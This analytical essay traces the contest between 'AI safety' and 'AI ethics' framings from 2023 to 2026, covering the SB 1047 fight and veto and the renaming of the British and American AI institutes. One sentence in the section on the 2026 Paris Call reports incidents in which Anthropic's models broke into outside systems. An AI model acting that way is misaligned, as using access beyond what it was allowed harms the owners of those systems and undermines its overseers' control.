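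The correction matters because the researchers had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance. Only the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment favours the distraction argument, and its corrected P value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 limit. In the larger third experiment the effect vanished and the estimate changed sign. On the other measures, extinction stories either did not change concern about present harms or raised it slightly. People also still rated AI as much more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and rated present harms as much more likely.

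The experiments are good evidence against the simple claim that a frightening headline makes a reader care less about biased software. They are weaker evidence about how editors and ministers divide their attention, because a participant can rate two dangers nine out of ten each, while editors and ministers have limited space and time. Reading five headlines in one sitting also can't reproduce the effect of months of coverage. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post, nevertheless took the experiments as proof that the common claim "simply is not true". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, draws a narrower conclusion. It treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

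### Money and officials' time

Donors gave more to AI ethics in 2023. In August the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, more than double its previous grant of $570,000 over five. It also gave Gebru's institute $1.1 million over two years, after $1 million over three in 2021. On the day the Bletchley summit opened, ten American foundations announced that they would spend more than $200 million on AI in the public interest, with an emphasis on present harms. Foundations plan grants months ahead, so some of these decisions may predate the extinction statement. Nobody knows what the ethics groups would have received if the public had never heard of existential risk.

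Officials' time is harder to expand, and the evidence on how they divided it is mixed. At Bletchley, three of the four roundtables on risk covered the safety camp's concerns. In the US Senate, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held nine forums on AI between September and December 2023. One was about alignment and "doomsday scenarios", while others covered jobs, elections, privacy and copyright.

Britain offers the best case that safety work displaced ethics work. The government set up a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in 2018. In September 2023, while the Frontier AI Taskforce was hiring, it let the centre's advisory board lapse, and in February 2024 it renamed the centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. The change removed "ethics" from the centre's name within months of "safety" appearing in the name of another official body. The timing fits the argument that safety distracted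 from ethics, but it fits just as well with a government that had tired of its ethics board and would have dropped it anyway. No document shows that the centre's budget paid for the taskforce.

### Does talk of extinction serve the companies?

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that investigates automated decisions, Kayser-Bril (2026) goes further and argues that AI companies wanted this distraction. He compares them with cigarette companies, whose executives met in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. He argues that AI companies found a new tactic, which is to play up future dangers. This makes present dangers look small and makes the companies seem like the only people able to control their own inventions.

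His evidence is mostly about timing. European negotiators were working on the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, when executives began to warn of catastrophe. Policy papers from the American government in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 had not listed the collapse of society among AI's risks. Von der Leyen repeated the extinction statement in September 2023 and within seconds praised the voluntary rules that companies had agreed to in the United States. None of the executives who had called for a pause in March paused, and Musk registered a new AI company, xAI, that same month.

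This last point counts against Musk, but less against Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who had never asked for the pause. Kayser-Bril also attributes the May statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, but the Center for AI Safety wrote it and they signed it. He thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it than that they conspired.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* uses the tobacco comparison to reach the opposite conclusion. Companies normally play down the dangers of their products, and one that says its product may kill everyone is taking a strange risk, since legislators might believe it and regulate at once. Kayser-Bril agrees that this is strange and remarks that even the nuclear industry never tried it. He takes it as a sign of cunning, but it could equally be a sign of sincerity. Shane Legg of DeepMind studied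 superintelligence for his doctorate before he had a company to protect. Altman called superintelligence a threat to humanity's existence in early 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI.

In June 2023 *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken the AI Act, arguing that its general-purpose systems should not count as high-risk, while Altman was publicly calling for regulation. This supports the charge of double-dealing, but it does not show that OpenAI used extinction warnings to lobby, because the company had sent those arguments to Brussels in 2022, before the warnings of 2023.

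The law's final text also fits poorly with the theory that AI companies used extinction warnings to avoid new obligations. In December 2023, negotiators agreed to add duties for makers of the largest general-purpose models, including those companies, on the ground that the models might pose "systemic" risks. The most serious attempt to remove those duties came from the French, German and Italian governments, which wanted to protect European start-ups from burdensome rules.

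Companies also used the argument that extinction warnings distracted from present harms. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, said around the time of the Bletchley summit that speculative and somewhat futuristic predictions should not crowd out current problems. Meta was then giving away its language models for others to adapt, and rules written to prevent catastrophe would have made that harder.

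## 2024: the fight over California's AI safety bill

On 7 February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, the first large test of the safety label in an American legislature. The bill would have placed several obligations on the companies whose executives had signed the extinction statement, which itself imposed none. Its three sponsors were the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice (now Encode), and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns against concentrated economic power. Both houses of the legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

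### Should "AI safety" include bias?

That spring, people in the field were still arguing about what "AI safety" covered. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) reported on a March panel at the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advises the White House. Since ChatGPT's release, the term had expanded to cover extinction, algorithmic bias and the ethnic mix of people in AI-generated pictures.

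Yudkowsky wanted one name for the project of "having AIs not kill everyone" and another for getting banks to make fair loans with AI, because he thought different problems need different thinking. He told Albergotti that most people who worked on AI bias had been scornful of extinction risk, and he guessed that they were broadening every term for work against extinction in order to sabotage it. He offered no evidence for this, and by Krueger's account safety advocates had begun broadening the term themselves around 2015.

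Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought "AI safety" had always been a broad term. She said that academics and companies' trust and safety teams had used it that way from the start, and that the British government narrowed it by limiting its AI Safety Institute to technical questions about future systems. She cited Kamala Harris's London speech as evidence that American policy also covered fraud against the elderly and the surveillance of workers. Nelson and Yudkowsky may both be right about the people they knew. Her better argument, which does not depend on this history, appeared in *Science* the previous July. She wrote that people use unchecked technology to pursue power and profit at the expense of rights and democracy, so making advanced AI safe means protecting rights and democracy too.

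People in Washington had a more tactical worry. Someone who attended the panel told Albergotti that if "safety" covered both bioweapons and content moderation, conservatives might start to hear it as "woke AI". The fear was reasonable, because Google's Gemini had recently drawn America's founders as Black. Anthony Aguirre, who ran the Future of Life Institute, advised people to name the specific problem they meant, such as deepfakes. Albergotti compared a broad "AI safety" to a workplace safety agency that also had to fight discrimination, retrain laid-off workers and cut carbon emissions. That comparison is a good argument for giving an agency a narrow job, but a movement looking for allies isn't limited in the same way.

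### What the bill required

SB 1047 used the narrow meaning. In its final form, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold in Biden's executive order, and cost more than $100 million. It also covered a modified version if someone had put at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and more than $10 million into fine-tuning it, which means training an existing model further on new data. The duties existed to prevent "critical harm", which meant any of the following if a covered model caused or "materially enabled" it:

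- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it
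- other harms to public safety and security of comparable severity

Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

The bill required developers, before training a covered model, to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that set out their tests and the conditions for a shutdown. Before release, they had to run the tests and take reasonable care to add safeguards. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They also had to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general. Companies that rented out large amounts of computing power had to check who their customers were. The bill also gave legal protection to employees who reported violations or dangerous models, which was one reason the former OpenAI employee Daniel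 Kokotajlo gave the news outlet CalMatters for supporting it, according to an article on The Markup's site (2024).

SB 1047's definition of critical harm would not have covered an algorithm that wrongly refused loans to a million people. California was considering discrimination separately, in AB 2930, which would have required developers and users of automated decision tools to assess the tools' effects every year. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 2930, chaired the Assembly committee that rewrote much of SB 1047 in June. So the legislature was already dividing the work roughly as Yudkowsky wanted, but neither bill became law. AB 2930 died at the end of the same session.

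### "Safe and secure innovation"

In 2023 Wiener introduced a forerunner to SB 1047 called the Safety in Artificial Intelligence Act, according to Wikipedia's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The article's title is SB 1047's official name, which adds "secure" and "innovation" to the older label. Wiener called the bill "pro safety and pro innovation" at a hearing on 23 April, according to CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2024). The legislature's findings, which do not mention extinction, begin with California's lead in AI, then cover medicine and wildfire forecasting before weapons of mass destruction.

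The sponsors' letters may have shifted in the same direction. In April the Center for AI Safety quoted its own extinction statement to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The passage that Assembly analysts printed from its lobbying arm's letter in June is instead about citizens' safety, national security and fairer conditions for academics and start-ups. The analysts chose the extracts, so this is only weak evidence of a shift. They also brought extinction back into the discussion by reprinting the extinction statement and two paragraphs of the pause letter, and by describing the bill as a framework for a risk "potentially resulting in human extinction".

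Opponents readily used the language of the new title too. In its *Floor Alert* (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators "We support safe and secure innovation of AI models" and urged them to vote no. The word "innovation" was presumably meant to reassure businesses, but it had not won them over.

### Who registered support and opposition

Two committee analyses list the organisations that took a formal position. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024) dates from 2 April, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) from 18 June. The counts below group these organisations by main activity.

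| Type of organisation | Support, April | Support, June | Oppose, April | Oppose, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety groups | 16 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Ethics, civil rights and progressive groups | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Unions | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Companies, mostly small | 18 | 17 | 0 | 2 |
| Investors | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Universities | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Business associations | 0 | 0 | 9 | 17 |
| Total | 41 | 39 | 9 | 19 |

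In June the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy, which defend civil liberties, said they would support the bill if its author amended it. Two more industry groups opposed the bill unless he amended it. The table does not include these four groups.

Some of the sorting is debatable. Encode Justice counts as a safety group because its letter was about frontier models, but it had started in 2020 with a campaign against algorithms in bail decisions. The 17 companies were also less independent of the safety movement than they look. AE Studio does alignment research alongside its software business, and Elicit grew out of a non-profit that studied alignment. The companies building the largest models appear on neither side because they mostly worked through trade associations or wrote their own letters.

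The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysts wrote that "labor organizations" supported the bill, but their list of supporters included only one, a council of ironworkers. By June the list no longer included the ironworkers, but it did include the state council of the Service Employees International Union. The Future of Life Institute was also missing, although it was still campaigning for the bill, so a group's absence from the list does not prove that it had stopped supporting the bill.

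Few AI ethics groups took part. The Assembly analysts quoted Nelson's Blueprint at length and also quoted the AI principles of TechEquity, a group that campaigns on technology and inequality, but TechEquity did not register support. Gebru's institute and Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League registered neither support nor opposition. Businesses from well outside the AI industry did register positions, and the June opponents included associations for land title companies, petrol stations and road barrier suppliers.

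### Supporters with other reasons

Economic Security California Action said little about catastrophe when it argued for the bill. It told senators that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled the computing power and large models that everyone else in AI needed, and could favour their own businesses. Early versions of SB 1047 required these companies to publish uniform prices and forbade unlawful price discrimination. The bill also proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics and start-ups. Even the Chamber of Progress, a technology lobby group that opposed the bill, praised this proposal. The Future of Life Institute liked the idea too, but warned that if CalCompute relied on private donations, the companies the state was trying to regulate might end up funding it.

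The bill gained more allies over the summer. *What is California's SB-1047?* (2024), a blog post from the end of August, lists the Los Angeles Area Chamber of Commerce as a supporter, which put that chamber at odds with the state chamber. In September the actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged Newsom to sign. Actors had reason to fear AI, since studios could replace them with digital copies and strangers were making fake pornography of celebrities. SB 1047 dealt with neither problem, and Newsom had just signed two other bills on digital copies, but the union's president and a dozen members of its national board still signed a letter supporting SB 1047.

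SAG-AFTRA, which later signed the pro-human declaration, supported SB 1047 in 2024. At least one of that campaign's best-known allies had therefore worked with safety advocates before they used the word "human" to appeal to it. Unions had attacked the Bletchley summit ten months earlier, partly because of AI companies' role in it, whereas SB 1047 would have put duties on those companies. Unions may have cared more about what safety advocates were asking for than about what they called it.

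### How the amendments changed companies' positions

Under the first version of the bill, developers had to decide before training a model whether they could rule out dangerous capabilities. If they could, the model was exempt from most of the bill's requirements. CalChamber (2024) argued in April that AI safety was a federal matter, and later objected that developers couldn't know what a model would be able to do until they had trained it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed that the requirement was confusing and removed the exemption in June, so every covered model now needed a risk assessment.

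Anthropic wrote to the legislature in July that it could not support the bill unless Wiener amended it. It wanted the state to hold companies responsible for catastrophes they failed to prevent, rather than enforce detailed rules before any harm occurred. It also wanted the bill to drop the Frontier Model Division, a new regulator. On 15 August Wiener accepted several of its suggestions. The main changes appear in the marked-up text in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) and in Tech Policy Press's legislative tracker.

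| Provision | June version | After 15 August |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's duty | Give "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | Take "reasonable care" |
| False statements about compliance | Perjury, a crime | Civil penalties |
| Regulator | Frontier Model Division, under a new board | No division; the board stays |
| Penalties before any harm | Broader powers for the attorney general | Narrower powers |
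| Fine-tuned models | Covered from 3 × 10²⁵ operations | Must also cost over $10 million |
| Outside audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |

"Reasonable care" is the ordinary standard in negligence law, so courts already had long experience with it, and it requires less of a developer than an assurance does. But the amendments also tightened the bill by starting audits two years earlier. Writing for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin said the bill had been "light-touch" from the beginning.

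On 21 August Dario Amodei told Newsom that the bill was "substantially improved", to the point that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". He added that Anthropic was not certain of this, and the company did not formally endorse the bill. Fortune (2024) also linked Anthropic's warmer attitude to the amendments. The bill had the same title in July, when Anthropic declined to support it, so the title can't explain the change. This is about the clearest case in this history where the effect of a label can be separated from the effect of content, although it concerns one company that already had close ties to the safety movement.

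Elon Musk, who by then ran xAI, wrote a few days later that California should probably pass the bill. Google, Meta and OpenAI stayed opposed. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Wiener that the federal government should set such rules and that the bill could slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state. Altman had signed the extinction statement fifteen months earlier, but the signature was a poor guide to how his company would lobby. This doesn't necessarily make him a hypocrite, since a person can believe in a risk and still dislike a particular bill.

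Investors objected even though the bill exempted almost every start-up they owned. Fortune reported that OpenAI, the start-up incubator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had registered lobbyists working on the bill. Many start-ups build on open models such as Meta's. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* collected objections to how the bill treated open models, including one from Jon Askonas of the Foundation for American Innovation, who said developers would face indefinite liability when someone hostile retrained their model. If Meta stopped releasing models as a result, even exempt start-ups would suffer.

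The Assembly analysts, who thought the bill's requirements were "not onerous", accepted part of this argument. According to leaked figures, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. OpenAI's own guidance said that a model's behaviour could begin to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the analysts put at about 200,000 tokens:

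13,000,000,000,000 / 200,000 = 65,000,000

Someone might alter a model using one 65-millionth as much data as its original training, while the first developer remained responsible until the fine-tuning used nearly a third of the original computing power. The analysts said it was not clear that any developer could guarantee safety over that range. The August amendments did little about this. A new cost threshold protected small firms that fine-tune models, but it left the original developer responsible for the models those firms made. The change from assurance to reasonable care helped more, because a developer who had taken sensible precautions would have a defence.

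### Opposition in Congress and the universities

Some of the bill's most damaging opponents were Democrats, the party of both Wiener and Newsom. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, wrote to Wiener in August that his bill concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrable ones such as discrimination, disinformation, deepfakes and lost jobs. She and seven other members of California's congressional delegation then asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. They argued that it was premature, because federal testing standards were unfinished, and that it would hurt open models. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed".

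Lofgren's letter used the distraction argument against an actual bill. It is hard to say how much the argument influenced her, because she also raised objections about open models and federal authority that would have applied to a broader safety bill. Adding provisions on discrimination would have answered one of her complaints but given businesses more to oppose, and AB 2930 failed even though it didn't involve extinction scenarios.

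Academics were also divided over the bill. CalChamber (2024) publicised letters opposing it from AI researchers at seven University of California campuses, the University of Southern California and Stanford, and an article against it in *Fortune* by Fei-Fei Li, a well-known computer scientist at Stanford. Hinton, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, supported the bill, as did more than a hundred current and former employees of the leading AI companies.

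### Rival polls

In his press release on the bill's passage, Wiener claimed that polls had "repeatedly shown overwhelming, bipartisan support" and that tech workers supported it more than the general public did. Polls paid for by the bill's supporters did show this. One poll, conducted for the Center for AI Safety, found that 77% of Californians favoured making companies test AI models for safety risks before release, according to Wikipedia's article on the bill.

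The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, polled Californians on SB 1047. It described a law under which companies would "conduct safety tests" and face liability if their models caused "catastrophic harm" and they "did not take appropriate precautions". In late August, 70% supported the bill and 13% opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce also commissioned a poll, in which pollsters told people about a "new California state regulatory agency" and said that small start-ups might pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines" if they did not carry out "orders from state bureaucrats". In that poll, 28% supported the bill and 46% opposed it.

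Support for the same bill differed by 42 percentage points. Both questions were leading, but the chamber's was also misleading about whom the bill covered, since a company that spends $100 million on computing power for a single model is not a small start-up. The size of the fines was plausible. The June version set the maximum penalty at 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $100 million, those penalties would be $10 million and $30 million.

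The institute's question was also biased, since it mentioned no drawbacks and few people will defend a company that did not take appropriate precautions. The gap between the two polls cannot measure the effect of the word "safety", because the polls described different consequences and were separate surveys, not a random split of one sample. The results suggest that many Californians had no settled view of SB 1047, which limits how much a legislator could have learned from either poll.

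### The veto

The Senate first passed SB 1047 in May, by 32 votes to 1. Amendments then made the bill milder, but opposition in the Senate grew. The Assembly approved the amended version by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to it the next day by 30 to 9.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, mainly because it used size and cost to determine which models to regulate. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, he wrote, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether someone was using the system in a high-risk setting, to make critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems behave. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and pointed out that he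 had signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the previous month.

The objection about size is only partly fair. Cost is a crude guide to danger, as the Assembly analysts had recognised when they proposed letting a regulator update the computing threshold from 2027. But the bill's supporters had chosen a high threshold largely to spare start-ups, and lowering it to cover small models would have brought in the companies Newsom wanted to protect. His second objection, that the bill ignored how people use a system, closely resembles the CalChamber coalition's complaint in June that the bill regulated the technology instead of its high-risk applications. AI ethics researchers also tend to judge a system by where it is used and whom it affects. The resemblance to CalChamber's complaint does not prove that lobbying decided the veto, and Newsom may have had political reasons that he left out of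 the message.

He did not reject the safety label. He set up a working group on frontier AI to develop what he called "workable guardrails". Li, who had argued against SB 1047 in *Fortune*, became one of the group's leaders, as Wiener's office later noted. The group's work prepared the way for SB 53, the successor bill Wiener introduced in 2025.

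## 2025: governments drop the word safety and advocates turn to security and innovation

Five weeks after Newsom's veto, Donald Trump won the presidential election. By June 2025, both Britain and the United States had removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. Some advocates began to talk about security, and others argued that safety rules would help innovation. Advocates also won their first state laws on frontier AI, which required much less than SB 1047 would have.

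### From "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact"

On 11 February 2025 JD Vance, the American vice-president, told a summit in Paris that his subject was "AI opportunity", and that safety had been the title of an earlier conference. His best-known line, which The Spectator's *Read* put above the speech, was that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he said that restricting AI now would "unfairly benefit incumbents", and complained that European rules stopped adults from reading opinions that governments considered misinformation. Vance thus associated safety with protection for big companies and censorship, whereas the organisers at Bletchley had mostly been thinking about weapons and loss of control.

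He was friendlier to security. Miles Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, wrote in *Emergency blog post* that it was "heartening" to hear him raise the subject. Brundage had travelled to Paris partly for the AI Security Forum, a side event.

NPR's Shivaram (2025) covered Vance's speech in a report on how the summits were becoming "less and less about safety". The summits' titles had begun to change well before he spoke.

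| Summit | Title | Place of safety on the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | The main subject |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | One of three themes, with innovation and inclusivity |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Part of "trust in AI", one of five themes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | "Safe and Trusted AI", one of seven themes |

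South Korea and France chose their summit titles while Biden was still president, so Trump's election can't explain the first two changes. Each host had an AI industry to promote, which probably mattered more.

About 60 countries signed the Paris summit's closing statement. The United States and Britain refused, and the British government complained that the text did not address national security enough. In New Delhi, more than 80 countries and international bodies, including the United States, endorsed a declaration. The broader subject attracted more signatories than at Bletchley, where 28 countries and the European Union signed, but the New Delhi declaration was voluntary and committed them to little.

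France brought the word "safety" back on 9 November 2026, when six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. By then Anthropic had disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems. Events like these are a likelier reason for the word's return than anything advocates did with their vocabulary.

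### Britain's AI Security Institute

Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced the AI Security Institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference three days after Vance's speech. "The work of the AI Security Institute won't change," he said in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

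The announcement did change some of the work. Kyle set up a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on subjects including AI-made images of child sexual abuse. He also excluded bias from the institute's work, which eWeek noted was a significant departure from its original mandate. In November 2023 the institute's founders had promised to explore every risk, from social harms such as bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely.

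The institute's remit still included loss of control over AI. In a letter of 24 February, published by the UK Parliament, Kyle wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people. In July 2025, five months after the name change, the institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research into keeping AI systems under control. The fund brought new public money to one of the safety movement's oldest concerns. The AI Security Institute, now part of the Cabinet Office, describes its mission as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", and the mission statement mentions neither safety nor security.

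### Washington's Center for AI Standards and Innovation

In the United States, safety groups changed their vocabulary before the government did. In February 2025 they heard that the administration was about to dismiss staff at NIST, the standards agency that housed the American AI Safety Institute. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy told Fortune (2025) that the cuts would save a trivial amount and do "immense" harm to national security. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said that competition from China was growing and that NIST needed the resources to drive "responsible AI innovation".

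On 3 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that officials had used national security as a "guise" for censorship and regulation, but the tasks he gave the centre were largely about national security.

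CAISI continued some of the old institute's work. The institute had signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, and CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers and test whether their models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Its new tasks included looking for hidden backdoors in foreign AI systems and opposing "burdensome" regulation of American technology by other governments. Lutnick also told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", which could exclude much of the safety movement's agenda, since nobody can demonstrate a takeover by superintelligent AI before it happens.

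MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reported that Carson welcomed the change as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), writing from Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. The list of tasks gives some support to both views. The centre's later history favours Carvao, mainly because the public could see so little, rather than because of what the centre studied. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISI had no permanent leader, that its staff were reporting to the White House, and that it had stopped publishing its research. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had also withheld its voluntary framework for testing frontier models,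 which it finalised in August. The institute could have lost its independence in the same way if it had kept "safety" in its name.

### Seventeen kinds of expertise, then eleven

NIST also ran a consortium of more than 280 companies, universities and charities that advised on how to measure AI. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that the agency had sent members a new research agreement, in which it no longer listed AI safety, responsible AI or AI fairness among the skills it wanted from them and asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias". The old agreement had encouraged research into discrimination by AI models based on race, gender, age or wealth.

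NIST's public calls for members show a similar change. *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023) listed 17 areas of expertise. By October 2026 NIST had removed seven: AI safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, AI fairness, red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), human–AI teaming and socio-technical methods. It had added one, "security vulnerabilities", for a total of 11.

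These lists cover what NIST asked for, which may differ from what members did. When the agency renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium in May 2026, FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* noted that outsiders had been unable to tell what the group was doing, because NIST had not published records of its meetings or results. Some of the old subjects continued under other names. NIST restarted a group on chemical and biological security, planned a toolkit for assessing AI's risks, and kept a project for intelligence analysts called Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations, which concerns whether they can rely on a language model.

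In September 2026 the White House announced an executive order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (*Fact Sheet*, 2026), and NIST now invites organisations to help build "a measurement science for super intelligence". Trump called the new term much more accurate but added that it might sometimes be "too super", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). Some agencies kept using "AI". The federal government was now applying "super intelligence" to software that agencies already used, whereas Yudkowsky and Bostrom had used "superintelligence" for the machine they feared most.

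### What ethics researchers lost

Both research camps lost a word they valued, but governments cut more of the work that ethics researchers cared about. The British institute, Europe's best-funded public body for testing AI, kept studying the safety camp's main subjects, dangerous capabilities and loss of control, but dropped bias. The American institute kept most of its work on dangerous capabilities.

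Kyle said in his letter that his department was dealing with bias through other programmes, and named the Fairness Innovation Challenge. That competition offered companies up to £400,000 in total when it opened in 2023, while the institute's predecessor had started with £100 million. The difference roughly indicates how much ethics researchers had stood to gain from a broad meaning of "AI safety", although the institute had never promised them a fixed share of its money.

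The US government turned against parts of AI safety work as well as the name. By April 2025, an order to expunge "ideological bias" had begun to reach government scientists and their outside partners, Whitford (2025) reported in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*. Researchers could still use the word "bias" in grant applications, but officials now meant something different by it. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the government told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to managing AI risk, according to Brookings. EFF, the digital rights group that had wanted changes to SB 1047, said the plan also attacked measures to stop models from producing racist and sexist content.

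The safety groups did little to defend efforts to prevent bias. In its comment on the British renaming, the Center for AI Policy said that "the merit of preventing bias can be debated" and then turned to its own concern, unreliable systems. That response may have disappointed people who, like Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh in 2019, had asked the two camps to defend each other's concerns.

Some critics adopted the language of security to make their own arguments. Heidy Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, warned that "under the banner of security" the British institute might give frontier models superficial checks and approve them for military use too early. She argued that the models themselves threaten national security, because attackers can exploit them and extract sensitive training data. She wanted independent evaluation, insulated from industry partnerships. The British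 government had announced a partnership with Anthropic on the day it renamed the institute.

### Why some advocates chose "security"

Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) gives a linguistic explanation for the shift. English speakers use "safety" when something might fail, as in aviation, and "security" when someone might attack, as at an airport. Chinese uses one word, *ānquán*, for both. American politicians increasingly saw AI as a form of national power that China might steal or surpass, and "security" suited that view. Meanwhile, "AI safety" had come to include emotional harm, a partisan subject.

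Safety advocates could also accurately call some of their existing work "AI security". They already wanted companies to guard their models against theft, and governments to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

The word "security" fitted loss of control less well, because no outside attacker is involved. The Center for AI Policy compared focusing only on misuse to worrying about an aeroplane's pilot but not whether the plane is safe. It told American officials they could copy the new British name as long as their institute kept studying technical failures too. One proposed solution was to treat the AI system as the attacker. A commentator who thought Paris should have hosted an "AI Security Summit" wanted advocates to present AI as "a potential adversary in its own right". He argued that safety concerns the harm we might do to others, while security concerns the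 harm others might do to us, and that governments would cooperate only in response to the second.

Opponents of safety rules also liked the new word. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, praised Vance for moving "beyond safety debates" and cited Britain's renaming as evidence that other countries also wanted to reframe the conversation. Since the word pleased both advocates and opponents of safety rules, at least one side had probably misunderstood what it would get.

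### Leicht's objection

In early 2025 the policy writer Anton Leicht argued that changing "safety" to "security" would not repair the movement's position. He thought its successes in 2023 had depended on two conditions that no longer held. Politicians had known they didn't understand AI, so they welcomed experts who explained it and warned about it. Nobody yet associated those warnings with a party, so advocates could talk to conservatives about national security and to liberals about big technology companies. By 2025 politicians thought they understood AI, and Republicans associated safety with Biden.

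The movement also had little to offer politicians in return. Voters told pollsters they supported safety rules, but few ranked the subject among their priorities. Democrats had not campaigned on safety and hardly protested when Trump abandoned it. Safety rules looked too expensive to rest on quiet agreement between the parties, which works for cheaper policies.

Leicht used the biblical story of Saul, who became Paul, to illustrate the problem. If Paul from AI security asks Congress for the same limits on open models that Saul from AI safety wanted a year earlier, someone will notice that they are the same man, and Paul will need a better answer than "security sounds great to Republicans". Leicht argued that a new name could signal a real change of agenda, but only if advocates changed the agenda first, and saw very little discussion of which demands they would give up.

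This argument is persuasive about senior politicians, whose staff can look up who supported SB 1047. It may be less true of busy state legislators or voters, who will not check. Leicht conceded that a new name might eventually catch on, but thought the movement could not wait that long.

His practical advice has a more mixed record. He warned against "poisoned wins", such as another fight in the California legislature or alliances with people worried about jobs. He said these would tie the movement to unpopular laws and make a later change of agenda less believable. Within eight months, advocates had joined a very diverse alliance that stopped a federal ban on state AI laws, and had won a law in California. A political reaction followed, including an executive order against state AI laws, though Trump's allies had wanted to override those laws before either victory.

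### Two new names and their stated reasons

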